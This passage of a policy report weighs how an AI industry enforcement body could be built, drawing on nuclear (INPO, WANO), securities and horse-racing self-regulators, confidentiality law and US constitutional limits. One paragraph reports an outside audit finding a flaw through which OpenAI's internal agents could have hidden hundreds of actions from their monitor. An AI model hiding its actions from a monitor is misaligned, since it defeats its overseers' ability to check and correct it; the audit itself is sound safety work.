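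The INPO case lasted eight years. Two appeals panels thought the NRC had not proved enough under this test, and the full court then reheard the case. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992) kept the old test for information that firms must give the government but created an easier one for information they volunteer, which an agency could now withhold if the supplier would not customarily make it public. INPO's reports qualified, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) notes that they might have failed the old test. The vote was seven to four, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, wrote the dissent.

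In 2019 the Supreme Court replaced this standard in a case about how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. According to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), a 6–3 majority rejected the appeals court's framework. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given "an assurance of privacy" (quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*). The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

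The new standard is easier on companies because it no longer matters much whether they had to hand over the information, and nobody has to prove substantial competitive harm. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that some companies may share more with the government as a result.

FOIA would therefore probably not make an AI industry body's inspection findings public. The body would be private, so the act would not normally cover its files. If it sent a report to CAISI under a promise of confidentiality, CAISI could probably withhold that too. Congress would have to write any duty to publish into the statute that creates the body. Using public inspectors would not necessarily make the findings public either. The judge in 1990 observed that if the NRC's own investigators had written the same reports, a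 different exemption would probably have protected them.

### What the leaked evaluations revealed

Public Citizen lost its lawsuit in March 1993, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By December it had obtained confidential INPO evaluations of 56 nuclear facilities, which were more sensitive than the reports it had sued for, and it would not say how it got them.

Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same facilities and reported that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the problems INPO found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC had addressed 13 of the 35 problems with operators' training and qualifications. Public Citizen's nuclear project, which opposed nuclear power, presented the gap as proof that the NRC had given up on tough regulation. An NRC spokesman replied that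 INPO looked at more than safety and could be expected to list more problems.

Senators asked for a better answer, and the NRC went through the five INPO findings on Davis-Besse in Ohio one by one. In its letter to Senator Howard Metzenbaum (1994), the NRC accepted that Public Citizen had reported the findings accurately. Public Citizen said that the NRC had ignored three of them and contradicted the other two.

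The NRC had a fair explanation for much of this. INPO's evaluation covered about two weeks in detail, while the public assessment summarized 12 to 24 months of inspections. The NRC had supposedly ignored three problems. The first, poor teamwork in simulated emergencies, resembled concerns in its inspection reports that it had not thought serious enough for the summary. The second was late reporting of equipment failures to a database that INPO ran and the NRC did not require. The NRC had missed the third, inaccurate measurement of workers' radiation doses, but judged it minor. It also denied any real contradiction over training.

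Under NRC policy, staff were normally not to refer to INPO's findings or follow them up unless the findings raised a significant safety issue. An inspector could therefore have read about a problem that the public assessment omitted, so counting omissions exaggerates how much the NRC missed.

But the review found that the NRC supervisor responsible for Davis-Besse had not read INPO's evaluations, which supervisors were supposed to read when they visited plants. The NRC found similar lapses at other sites, and it discovered the problem only after someone leaked the evaluations. In 1990, House members including Edward Markey had asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine whether the NRC was treating INPO's work as a substitute for its own, but at least some supervisors were not reading that work.

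The NRC was reassured that it and INPO broadly agreed about Davis-Besse. Eight years later, workers found a hole in the reactor's lid that both had missed. Two inspectors who agree can both be wrong, and outsiders are unlikely to notice the error when only one of them publishes its findings.

### The case for naming violators

A private enforcer can name offenders and still get information, as FINRA does. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record on BrokerCheck for free. FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to answer questions, so its examiners depend less on goodwill than INPO's do. An AI body with a similar power could also publish more of its findings and still get information from developers.

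Public records let outsiders check the regulator as well as the brokers. The research on repeat offenders and erased complaints depended on these records, and nobody has been able to do comparable work on INPO's confidential ratings. But publicity works only if someone acts on it, and many firms still hire brokers with bad records.

The electricity industry has argued over whether to name violators. NERC used to publish notices of penalties for breaking its cyber and physical security standards without identifying the company. In August 2019, after a surge of FOIA requests for the names, staff at FERC and NERC proposed a compromise in which a public cover letter would give the violator's name, the standards it broke and the amount of the penalty, while the details of the violation stayed secret. Utility Dive reports that the proposal drew 77 sets of comments from utilities, officials and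 members of the public.

In September 2020 the staff instead decided to keep the entire notice secret. Tyson Slocum, who directed Public Citizen's energy program, called the new plan "a complete 180". The staff feared that even a name and a list of standards would help attackers choose a target. A hacker who learned that a utility had failed to control remote access to its systems, for example, would know where to start looking.

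Naming a utility could help an attacker, which is a strong reason for secrecy while the security weakness still exists and a weaker one after the utility has fixed it. A company that neglected security once may still be neglecting it elsewhere, so its name can remain useful to an attacker for some time. The name is also useful to customers and to the state officials who set the company's rates. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the size of a penalty without a name, and NERC had published penalties in that form for years. The staff could have kept withholding names while still disclosing the penalties.

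An AI body could not rely on NERC's old method of publishing findings without names. If there were only six developers, readers could often guess the culprit from a few details about the model. If they couldn't, a report that "one developer" had hidden a failed test would cast suspicion on all six, giving the five innocent developers a good reason to want the name published.

### What the public can see of AI testing now

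The White House has withheld even the rules for testing, deciding to show the framework required by the June 2 order only to companies that might take part. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft on August 4. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

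In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organizations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The group included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree about regulation. The signers accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards, requirements and procedures made public. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage regulatory capture. Smaller companies also attended the August meeting, which weakens that complaint a little, but a startup that wasn't invited still could not find out whether its next model would qualify for testing.

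Neither candor nor security justifies hiding a whole rulebook. The government needs to hide the exact test questions, but it can still say that it tests for bioweapons knowledge, which models it tests, and what happens if a model does badly.

The Accord has the opposite arrangement. Its text is public, but companies don't have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out. A customer could therefore know who audits OpenAI without knowing what the auditor found.

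OpenAI has allowed more than this. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that the researchers could see internal code, documentation and the instructions given to the monitor, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff. They had to work on OpenAI's devices at its premises, with an escort.

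METR published the results on October 22 and named OpenAI. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI redacted the steps for exploiting it, and METR disclosed the redaction. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has checked.

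This shows that outsiders can have deep access and still publish their findings, but it is only one case, and OpenAI agreed to it. A company that disliked the headlines could refuse the next request, and staff might say less to an inspector who could also punish their employer. OpenAI also controlled the redactions. An enforcement body should let the developer propose redactions but decide on them itself, with an appeal to the supervisor.

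### Partial and delayed publication

Delayed release suits security flaws best. Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI body could do the same. If its inspectors found a gap in a developer's monitoring, for example, it could publish the finding once it had confirmed the fix or after 90 days, whichever came first. Without the deadline, a developer could delay publication by leaving the flaw unfixed. The supervisor could extend the deadline if publication would still be dangerous, and the exact steps of an attack could stay secret for longer.

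Findings published after a much longer delay would be nearly useless to customers, because the developer might have replaced the model by then. They would still help researchers judge the body's work.

Another option is to publish a rating for each developer and keep the details private. This would add public pressure to the kind INPO uses, but a single grade leaves out a great deal. The NRC gave Davis-Besse the second-best of three grades for radiation protection, and later said that knowing about the inaccurate dose measurements would not have changed the grade. Public grades would also lead to more disputes over inspections. Peach Bottom's managers fought over individual findings even when the rating was secret, and an AI developer with billions of dollars in sales at risk would fight harder. Inspectors might avoid these disputes by giving every developer the second-best grade.

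It would be better to publish specific failures. A finding such as "The developer released this model without running the required cyber test" is more useful to a customer than a grade, and harder to dispute. The body could publish the developer's name and the penalty together as soon as its decision took effect, and note any appeal. It could keep interview notes private and publish a summary of what went wrong without identifying the employees who explained it. That would address employees' fear of the boss, which Public Citizen described and which secrecy from the public does not relieve.

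The supervisor should get every finding in full, including ratings and the names of developers, regardless of what is made public. This will do little to discourage candor if the supervisor protects individual sources and can't punish a developer for a minor problem that it reported and fixed promptly. But access alone is not enough, as the unread evaluation at Davis-Besse shows, so the statute should require a named official at the supervising agency to respond in writing to each serious finding within, say, 30 days. An inspector general could then check a sample of the responses and publish how many were late or missing, without revealing anything about the models.

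## WANO and peer review across borders

FINRA, NERC and INPO inspect firms that a single national government can punish. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) covers reactors in more than 30 countries without government backing. A dangerous AI model could also come from any of several countries, so WANO's record helps show what companies can do about each other's safety when they don't share a regulator.

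### Why operators met in Moscow

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, hurt the reputation of nuclear plants that had little in common with the Chernobyl plant. According to WANO's own history, operators concluded that they could no longer work only within their own companies or countries. On May 15, 1989, nearly all of the world's 150 or so nuclear operating organizations met in Moscow to sign WANO's charter. Lord Marshall, a British electricity executive who became its first chairman, told them, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us" (the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. BRIEFING : Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*). The founders also wanted to improve the industry's public image, as did the chemical companies behind Responsible Care.

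Governments already had the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while WANO's members are the companies and state enterprises that run reactors. The IAEA's *Operators* page describes WANO as having no direct association with governments. This probably made the politics easier, because a Soviet plant manager could receive a British engineer as a colleague rather than as a foreign government's inspector. Operators could also change how their control rooms worked without waiting for a treaty.

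WANO now has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors. It has a London office and regional centers in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and has been setting up a fifth in Shanghai. Each member belongs to a center, which organizes that member's reviews. INPO runs the Atlanta center, and WANO modeled many of its programs on INPO's.

### A review from start to finish

WANO held its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. Reviews were voluntary then, but members now have a duty to host them. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described the process in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014.

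About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its procedures, test schedules, performance data and analyses of past problems. The team has a leader, who must have reached roughly the rank of plant manager, and up to 25 experienced people from other operators. Some of them come from abroad, with at least one from each regional center if possible.

WANO's reviewers spend at least ten long working days on site. They use much the same methods as INPO's inspectors but often work through interpreters. They cover operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, training and several other areas, and compare what they see with WANO's written description of an ideal plant. The team presents the main "areas for improvement", with likely causes, to the operator's chief executive, and a smaller team usually returns two years later to see what has changed.

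Only the operator and WANO's regional centers receive the peer review report, so WANO, unlike INPO, doesn't alert a regulator to unreported violations. Kovynev writes that WANO's reviewers are supposed to act as partners rather than inspectors. If an operator ignores them, the regional center can keep following up and offer expert help, but it cannot fine the operator or close the plant.

### What Fukushima exposed

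On March 11, 2011, a tsunami 14 to 15 meters high hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a wave of about 6 meters. The flood knocked out most of the plant's backup power, and three reactors melted down.

Before the Fukushima accident, WANO had reviewed TEPCO's three nuclear plants five times, including Fukushima Daiichi twice, and the company's head office once. According to TEPCO's report on the accident, WANO and other outside reviewers had found problems mainly in operations, maintenance and radiation control. The company fixed individual problems but rarely looked for their underlying causes. Its employees were constantly under some kind of review, and they seemed to focus on avoiding findings rather than learning from them.

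WANO had also sent operators two reports on the lessons of a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France, which disabled important safety systems at two of its four reactors. INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012) found that staff at Fukushima Daiichi decided the reports did not apply to them. They reasoned that Blayais had flooded because of an unusual combination of wind and river conditions, whereas their plant was on the ocean and they had already analyzed high winds. They should have asked whether anything else could flood their plant. Watertight doors, one of the French fixes, might have helped.

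WANO's reviews also had gaps. Felgate (2011), then WANO's managing director, told a summer school in Oxford in *Post-Fukushima WANO* that the organization had concentrated on preventing accidents and paid less attention to limiting the damage. His list of likely reforms shows that the core reviews had left out emergency planning, severe accident management, used fuel storage and plant design. WANO was also failing to enforce its existing rules. Its goal was to review every plant at least once every six years, but 21 plants had waited longer, some for 10 to 13 years. About 30 reactors reported no safety events to WANO.

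Felgate asked his audience whether WANO had failed, and in part it had. Its reviewers were not checking whether a plant could survive a flood larger than its designers expected, and nobody at WANO could make TEPCO act on the Blayais reports. Better reviews might still not have been enough, because a confidential recommendation does little to overcome objections about cost. TEPCO had separated the backup power equipment at its newer reactors but left the older ones at Fukushima Daiichi as they were, and its report suggests that many of its nuclear staff thought the work would cost too much.

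WANO did much better immediately after the disaster. Within six days it had asked operators to check their defenses against floods, earthquakes and the loss of all power, and to reply by mid-May. Operators did so for every commercial reactor except those at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. The most common weakness was that equipment a plant would need after an earthquake had not been built to withstand one.

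### How far the reforms went

A commission of 14 senior executives, including Russian, Ukrainian, Chinese and American members, proposed reforms, and WANO's members approved them unanimously in October 2011. The table compares the position before the accident with the progress WANO reported in the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

| Subject | Before Fukushima | By 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant reviews | Every six years, with many late | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
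| Severe accidents | Not a core subject | Plants assess themselves; WANO about to add guidelines to its review standards |
| Design | Not a core subject | Reviewers check how a plant manages its safety features, but not the design itself |
| Company headquarters | Some reviews | Every member reviewed at least once, then every six years |
| Grades | None from WANO | A confidential numerical rating for each plant |

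Nearly all the evidence that WANO carried out these reforms comes from WANO. Its spending on staff makes its account more believable. Will Dalrymple, who interviewed its leaders in 2013, reported that WANO expected to have nearly 400 staff the next year, up from 170 in 2011.

Defining WANO's role in plant design was the hardest reform and remains the least complete. WANO planned to finish this work by 2015, but in 2018 it still did not recommend design changes. Its reviewers could therefore criticize a plant for neglecting its flood doors, but they would not tell it to move its generators to higher ground.

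Jacques Regaldo, WANO's chairman in 2013, told Dalrymple that every reactor now reported events. That is an improvement, but a plant can report several minor events a year and still conceal a serious one. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its main and backup power for 12 minutes while it was shut down for refueling. Felgate (2012) told the next summer school, in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, that the station manager hid the power loss from both the regulator and his head office.

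WANO has since tried to rely less on occasional visits. It now monitors each plant's performance during the four years between reviews and adjusts its involvement based on the results.

### Why expulsion is a weak threat

Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*, reported that the reforms included sanctions for members that did not comply, but did not say what the sanctions were. The most obvious one is expulsion, which would deprive an operator of something valuable. Membership gives access to other plants' experience, and Regaldo said Saudi officials had pressed him to let them join before their country had chosen a type of reactor. But an expelled operator would keep its national license and continue running its reactors, and the other members would lose access to information about a plant they had reason to worry about.

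An American operator that defied INPO would still face its insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. WANO's members answer to dozens of regulators, some much stronger than others, and WANO does not send those regulators its reports. National differences also affect how much of WANO's advice members adopt. Zhou, Luo and Lee compared how Japan, China and South Korea had adopted WANO's practices on training and on learning from past events, and found structural barriers to bringing the three countries closer together.

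The war in Ukraine has tested WANO's reluctance to exclude anyone. Ukraine's plants had belonged to the Moscow center since 1989. On March 31, 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, WANO's board moved the national operator, Energoatom, and all its plants to the Paris center (Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022)). The closed Chernobyl plant followed in July. Energoatom had already agreed in 2019 that Paris would handle its reviews from 2022 (World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*), so the invasion was not the only reason for the transfer.

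The transfer included Zaporizhzhia, a six-reactor plant that Russian troops had already occupied. WANO supported the IAEA's work in Ukraine and helped Ukrainian operators directly, including through an online mission. It did not cut off the Russians. Tom Mitchell, then its chairman, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO prepares for growth of new nuclear* that "we don't want any power plant to become isolated". World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* reports that Moscow was still one of WANO's regional centers in 2025. Russian engineers' participation in reviews of Western plants would be a better sign of cooperation than the location of WANO's offices, but Mitchell did not say in either interview whether it continues.

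If WANO will not expel an operator whose government has seized another member's plant, it is unlikely to expel one for ignoring a review. Keeping Russian operators as members is still defensible, since an accident at a Russian plant would be no less dangerous during a war.

### American and Chinese AI developers

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and suggested that a global body modeled on the IAEA, rather than WANO, coordinate the work (QOSHE's *OpenAI’s Altman* (2026)). In May his colleague Chris Lehane proposed a US-led body that would include China, again citing the IAEA, according to the blog Demystify. Supporters of that idea told The Express Tribune (2026) that it could reduce the risk of an arms race and give the two countries a channel for discussing safety.

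The IAEA's members are governments, and its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI equivalent would need the US and Chinese governments to agree on what inspectors could see. A body like WANO could start with an agreement among companies, although in practice Chinese developers would need their government's permission, and American ones probably would too. The two kinds of body can also work together. WANO and the IAEA agreed in 2012 to exchange information and coordinate their reviews.

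Money would not be the main obstacle to peer review of AI developers. A team of 25 working for ten days would spend 250 working days, about one engineer's year. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, a review would cost about $1 million plus travel and preparation.

Access would be much harder to get. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that developers train frontier models in data centers that outsiders can barely see into, making it hard to tell whether a company is following agreed rules. Without records of computing use, a visiting team could not know whether the company had another model it wasn't showing.

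Governments might not let the review team in at all. WANO avoids export-controlled information and concentrates on management and behavior, but World Nuclear News' *WANO warns export controls are impacting its work* reports that export controls have increasingly kept some WANO employees out of reviews in other countries. AI reviewers would face tighter limits, because American and Chinese developers compete worldwide and both governments treat advanced models as a national security matter. It is hard to imagine the United States letting a Moonshot engineer spend two weeks inside Anthropic, or China allowing the reverse.

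Regional centers would solve part of this problem. An American center and a Chinese center could each review their own country's developers, with a few outsiders observing the less sensitive parts. WANO already counts reviews by other organizations, such as INPO, toward its requirements if they meet its standards. But each side would have to trust the other's center not to be lenient with its own companies. Such trust has developed slowly even in nuclear power, where WANO's Paris and Moscow centers did not carry out a joint review until 2017.

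Sharing accident reports would be a more realistic start. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own records, and a Chinese developer could do the same without letting anyone into its offices. The Blayais reports show that a warning is not enough, so members should have to answer, by a deadline, whether the same harm could happen to them in any other way. After Fukushima, WANO gave operators about eight weeks to respond to its request, which seems reasonable for AI developers too.

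An international body could do little to a developer that gave a false answer or none. The American and Chinese governments could each require their own companies to answer, and punish dishonest answers, without giving each other access to any models. Each would still have to take the other's enforcement largely on trust, and a manager who hid an incident from his own headquarters, as happened at Kori, could evade both governments' enforcement.

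## Constitutional limits on private enforcers in the United States

A body that enforces rules on AI developers would probably face a constitutional lawsuit soon after its first serious penalty. The developer could argue that the body is private and not under government control. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. Or the developer could argue that the body is really part of the government. The Constitution would then require the president, a court or a department head to appoint its leaders, and the president would need some way to remove them. Developers could also claim rights to a jury trial, due process and protection from unreasonable searches.

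It is hard to defend a self-regulatory body against both arguments at once. Congress can answer the complaint that the government lacks control over the body by giving an agency more power over it, but a body under very close control may start to look like part of the government.

### Coal, accountants and brokers

The private nondelegation doctrine grew out of *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a 1935 law that let the largest coal producers, in agreement with miners' representatives, set hours and wages that also bound their competitors. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" and objected that the private parties' interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business. AI developers writing rules for a competitor would be in much the same position.

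Congress tried again in 1937. Producers could still propose coal prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). In *Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), the Sixth Circuit recounted both cases and concluded that private firms may help an agency as long as the agency keeps the ultimate authority.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a small accounting firm challenged the PCAOB, the board that inspects auditors of public companies. Congress had called the board private, but the SEC appointed its five members, and both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could remove members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause too. Five justices held that these two layers of protection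 left the president with too little control. They struck down the board members' protection but let the board keep working.

The SEC accused a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge and ordered a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury in federal court before being fined, because the charge closely resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud. The case involved a government agency, so it did not settle whether a private body like FINRA must offer a jury.

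The private nondelegation doctrine had been dormant for so long that a Harvard Law Review comment, *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (2024), called it dead to both academia and the courts. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, revived it by challenging FINRA's fast-track case to expel the firm before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that expulsion without prior SEC review probably violated the doctrine. The majority reasoned that expulsion could close the firm, making a later review an "academic exercise". The ruling did not stop FINRA from fining or investigating Alpine. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) calls it the first successful blow to FINRA's enforcement power and reports that several broader challenges continued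 in the lower court.

The Supreme Court addressed the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas, and a private company estimates each quarter how much money the fund needs. The Court upheld this arrangement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could review its work afresh. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic", as quoted in the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). An AI self-regulatory body would do much more than arithmetic, so the decision offers only limited support for its constitutionality.

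### The horse-racing authority

Horse racing offers the best guide to how courts might treat an AI self-regulatory organization. In 2020 Congress replaced dozens of state systems with one national regulator, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, modeled on FINRA. The authority is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Anyone who races or trains the horses it covers must register with it and agree to follow its rules.

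At first the FTC had to approve any rule from the authority that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's judgment. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in November 2022 because the FTC lacked that power. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, borrowing from the law that governs FINRA. Every appeals court to consider the amended law has accepted its rulemaking system, but they have split over enforcement.

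| Date | Who acted | Rulemaking | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Struck down | Not decided |
| December 2022 | Congress | FTC can now change rules | Unchanged |
| 2023 | Sixth Circuit | Upheld | Upheld |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Upheld | Struck down |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Upheld | Upheld |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Sent all three cases back | Sent all three cases back |
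| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Upheld | Upheld |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Upheld | Struck down |

The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority can investigate, search, issue subpoenas, bring charges and impose fines before the FTC acts. In one case the court describes, three private investigators came to a woman's home, questioned her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She appealed to the FTC but settled with the authority, so the FTC never ruled on the investigators' conduct. In another case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. He got a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal.

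The Fifth Circuit therefore held that FTC review comes too late, and penalties normally take effect while an appeal is pending. The judges compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeders and write tickets, with the police reviewing only the fines. The authority can also sue people in federal court, and the law gives the FTC no part in that decision.

The Sixth Circuit focused on the FTC's power to review every penalty afresh and suspend it during the review. Some cases need no search or subpoena, such as one against a jockey filmed using the whip too much. The judges also thought the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get permission before it acts. In September 2025 the authority proposed such a rule for subpoenas and lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use a rule to change a division of labor that Congress wrote into the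 statute.

The Sixth Circuit's decision protects the authority less than it seems to. The states had brought a facial challenge, so they had to show that the enforcement provisions could never operate lawfully. The judges found some lawful uses and therefore did not decide whether the authority's lawsuits are valid, whether its investigators must respect the constitutional limits on searches, or whether people who register have given up their right to object. A developer that had lost the use of a model could raise all of these questions about an AI body.

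Both courts would probably accept a statute that gave the FTC explicit power to approve, stop or take over the authority's cases. They disagree largely about whether the FTC can give itself that power, so Congress could avoid most of that dispute by writing the power into an AI law.

An AI law would also have to satisfy the strictest court, because companies can often choose where to sue. SpaceX, one of the six companies that agreed to the December deadlines, has its headquarters in Texas and has already sued there to challenge the structure of the federal labor board.

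The Supreme Court has not yet resolved the split. In October 2024 it paused the Fifth Circuit's earlier ruling, and in June 2025 it told all three appeals courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. *Off to the Races* (2026), a July review by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that the Eighth Circuit had not yet issued its new decision. The Fifth Circuit had put its new decision on hold, so the authority kept operating in most of that court's territory. In May 2026, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to take their case, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (2026) completed its response on August 28.

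The authority also lost a case over its fees in April 2026, when a federal district court in Kentucky ruled for the racetrack company Churchill Downs, which had received a bill of roughly $2 million. FBT Gibbons reports that the judge found the authority's formula, which based fees on prize money, "arbitrary and capricious". The judge took that standard from the law on how federal agencies must act and applied it to fees set by a private body. The levy on computing that Thomas proposes for an AI body would need a careful written justification for the same reason.

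### When a private body counts as government

A body that a law calls private can still be part of the government for constitutional purposes. The main test comes from *Lebron* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government because Congress had created it by special law to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

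Applying that test, the Fifth Circuit found that the horse-racing authority was private. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law, and the government has no say in choosing its board. The Appointments Clause, which controls who may choose federal officers, therefore did not apply.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which favors free markets and limited government, thinks this kind of reasoning lets Congress avoid the Constitution. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues on the foundation's behalf that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a similar regulator for AI would be too. Morgan reasons that because FINRA enforces federal law, officers appointed under the Constitution should run it, and none do. The foundation has made the same argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

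Morgan's argument is serious, but it isn't current law. Even the Fifth Circuit, which struck down the horse-racing authority's enforcement powers, rejected much the same argument about its directors. A 2007 Justice Department opinion suggested that the Appointments Clause could cover private people with significant and lasting government authority, but the Fifth Circuit said only the Supreme Court could adopt that view in place of *Lebron*. The Supreme Court might do so, which would threaten FINRA as much as any AI body.

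History doesn't clearly favor Morgan either. Ryan (2026), in the Georgetown Journal of Law & Public Policy, notes that Congress has used private people for government work since the founding, including building lighthouses and bringing lawsuits on the government's behalf. But the government can take over those lawsuits or have them dismissed. An AI supervisor should have the same power over the industry body's cases.

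*Lebron* makes it risky to let the government choose most of an AI board's governors. Thomas's plan would probably pass the *Lebron* test because, after the first independent governors, the government could only veto candidates. A rule that the Commerce secretary always appoints the independent majority would probably fail.

### A supervisor the president controls

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the legal limit that let the president fire FTC commissioners, such as Rebecca Slaughter, only for cause. The six-to-three decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had supported the limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) says the decision covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.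 An AI supervisor would be such an agency whether Congress put it in the SEC, the Commerce Department or a new commission.

*Slaughter* helps a supervised AI body in one respect. The private nondelegation doctrine is partly about accountability, and the body would now answer to an agency whose leaders answer directly to the president. But the decision also makes the agency easier to misuse, because a president could fire its leaders for refusing to block a critic's model or for insisting on blocking a friend's.

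Thomas would guard against this kind of pressure by letting only the board remove governors, but that is risky. The Fifth Circuit found that the horse-racing authority had too much freedom partly because only its own board can remove its directors, whereas the SEC can remove FINRA's governors for cause. The agency supervising an AI self-regulatory organization should have the same power as the SEC. The statute could limit "cause" to serious misconduct or neglect and let a removed governor go to court, which would preserve much of the independence Thomas wants.

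If a court decided that the AI body was part of the government, even this protection would probably fail. *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Slaughter* together suggest that the president, or an official the president controls, would have to be able to fire the governors at will.

### Rules, inspections, fines and blocked models

In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, an August 2026 paper, Kevin Frazier asks whether a FINRA for AI could be lawful under these doctrines. In the abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog, he accepts that there is a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority but warns that supporters may overlook constitutional barriers. His essay for the Cato Institute describes the central difficulty, which is that the body may be unlawful if the government has too little control over it, but more control adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed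 to avoid.

Frazier would decide separately for each task how much control is necessary. Private bodies could do research, write technical standards, test models and audit companies. A hybrid public-private body might issue provisional certificates or recommend repairs under public criteria. Forcing a developer to disclose information would require the same agency decision or advance review as imposing a penalty or blocking a model. The cases support this approach well. The table applies it to an AI body, with suggested time limits.

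| Power | Likely to fail | More likely to survive | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | The supervisor can't reject or change a rule it dislikes | The supervisor has the final say before a rule takes effect | 14 days for test updates; months for major rules |
| Inspecting | The body alone can force companies to hand over records | The supervisor approves compulsory demands and can inspect by itself | About two days |
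| Fining | The fine is due before any review | The fine waits for the supervisor's decision | Up to 60 days |
| Blocking a model | The body orders the block, with review afterward | The supervisor issues the order | One to three days in an emergency |

**Rules.** Hassabis wants the body to update its tests every quarter. Ideally, changes would take effect immediately and the supervisor could reverse them later, as the SEC can with minor changes to FINRA's rules. But Thomas reads the doctrine as forbidding any rule from taking effect without government approval, and *Consumers' Research* gives that reading some support.

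The telephone fund's procedure may offer a way around the problem. Its private administrator also works quarter by quarter, and under FCC rules the resulting fee takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An AI supervisor could approve a general rule on what a biological test must measure and what score counts as failing. The body could then submit new questions every quarter, which would take effect after 14 days unless the supervisor objected. Changing the failing score would need full approval, because that score sets how much risk is acceptable.

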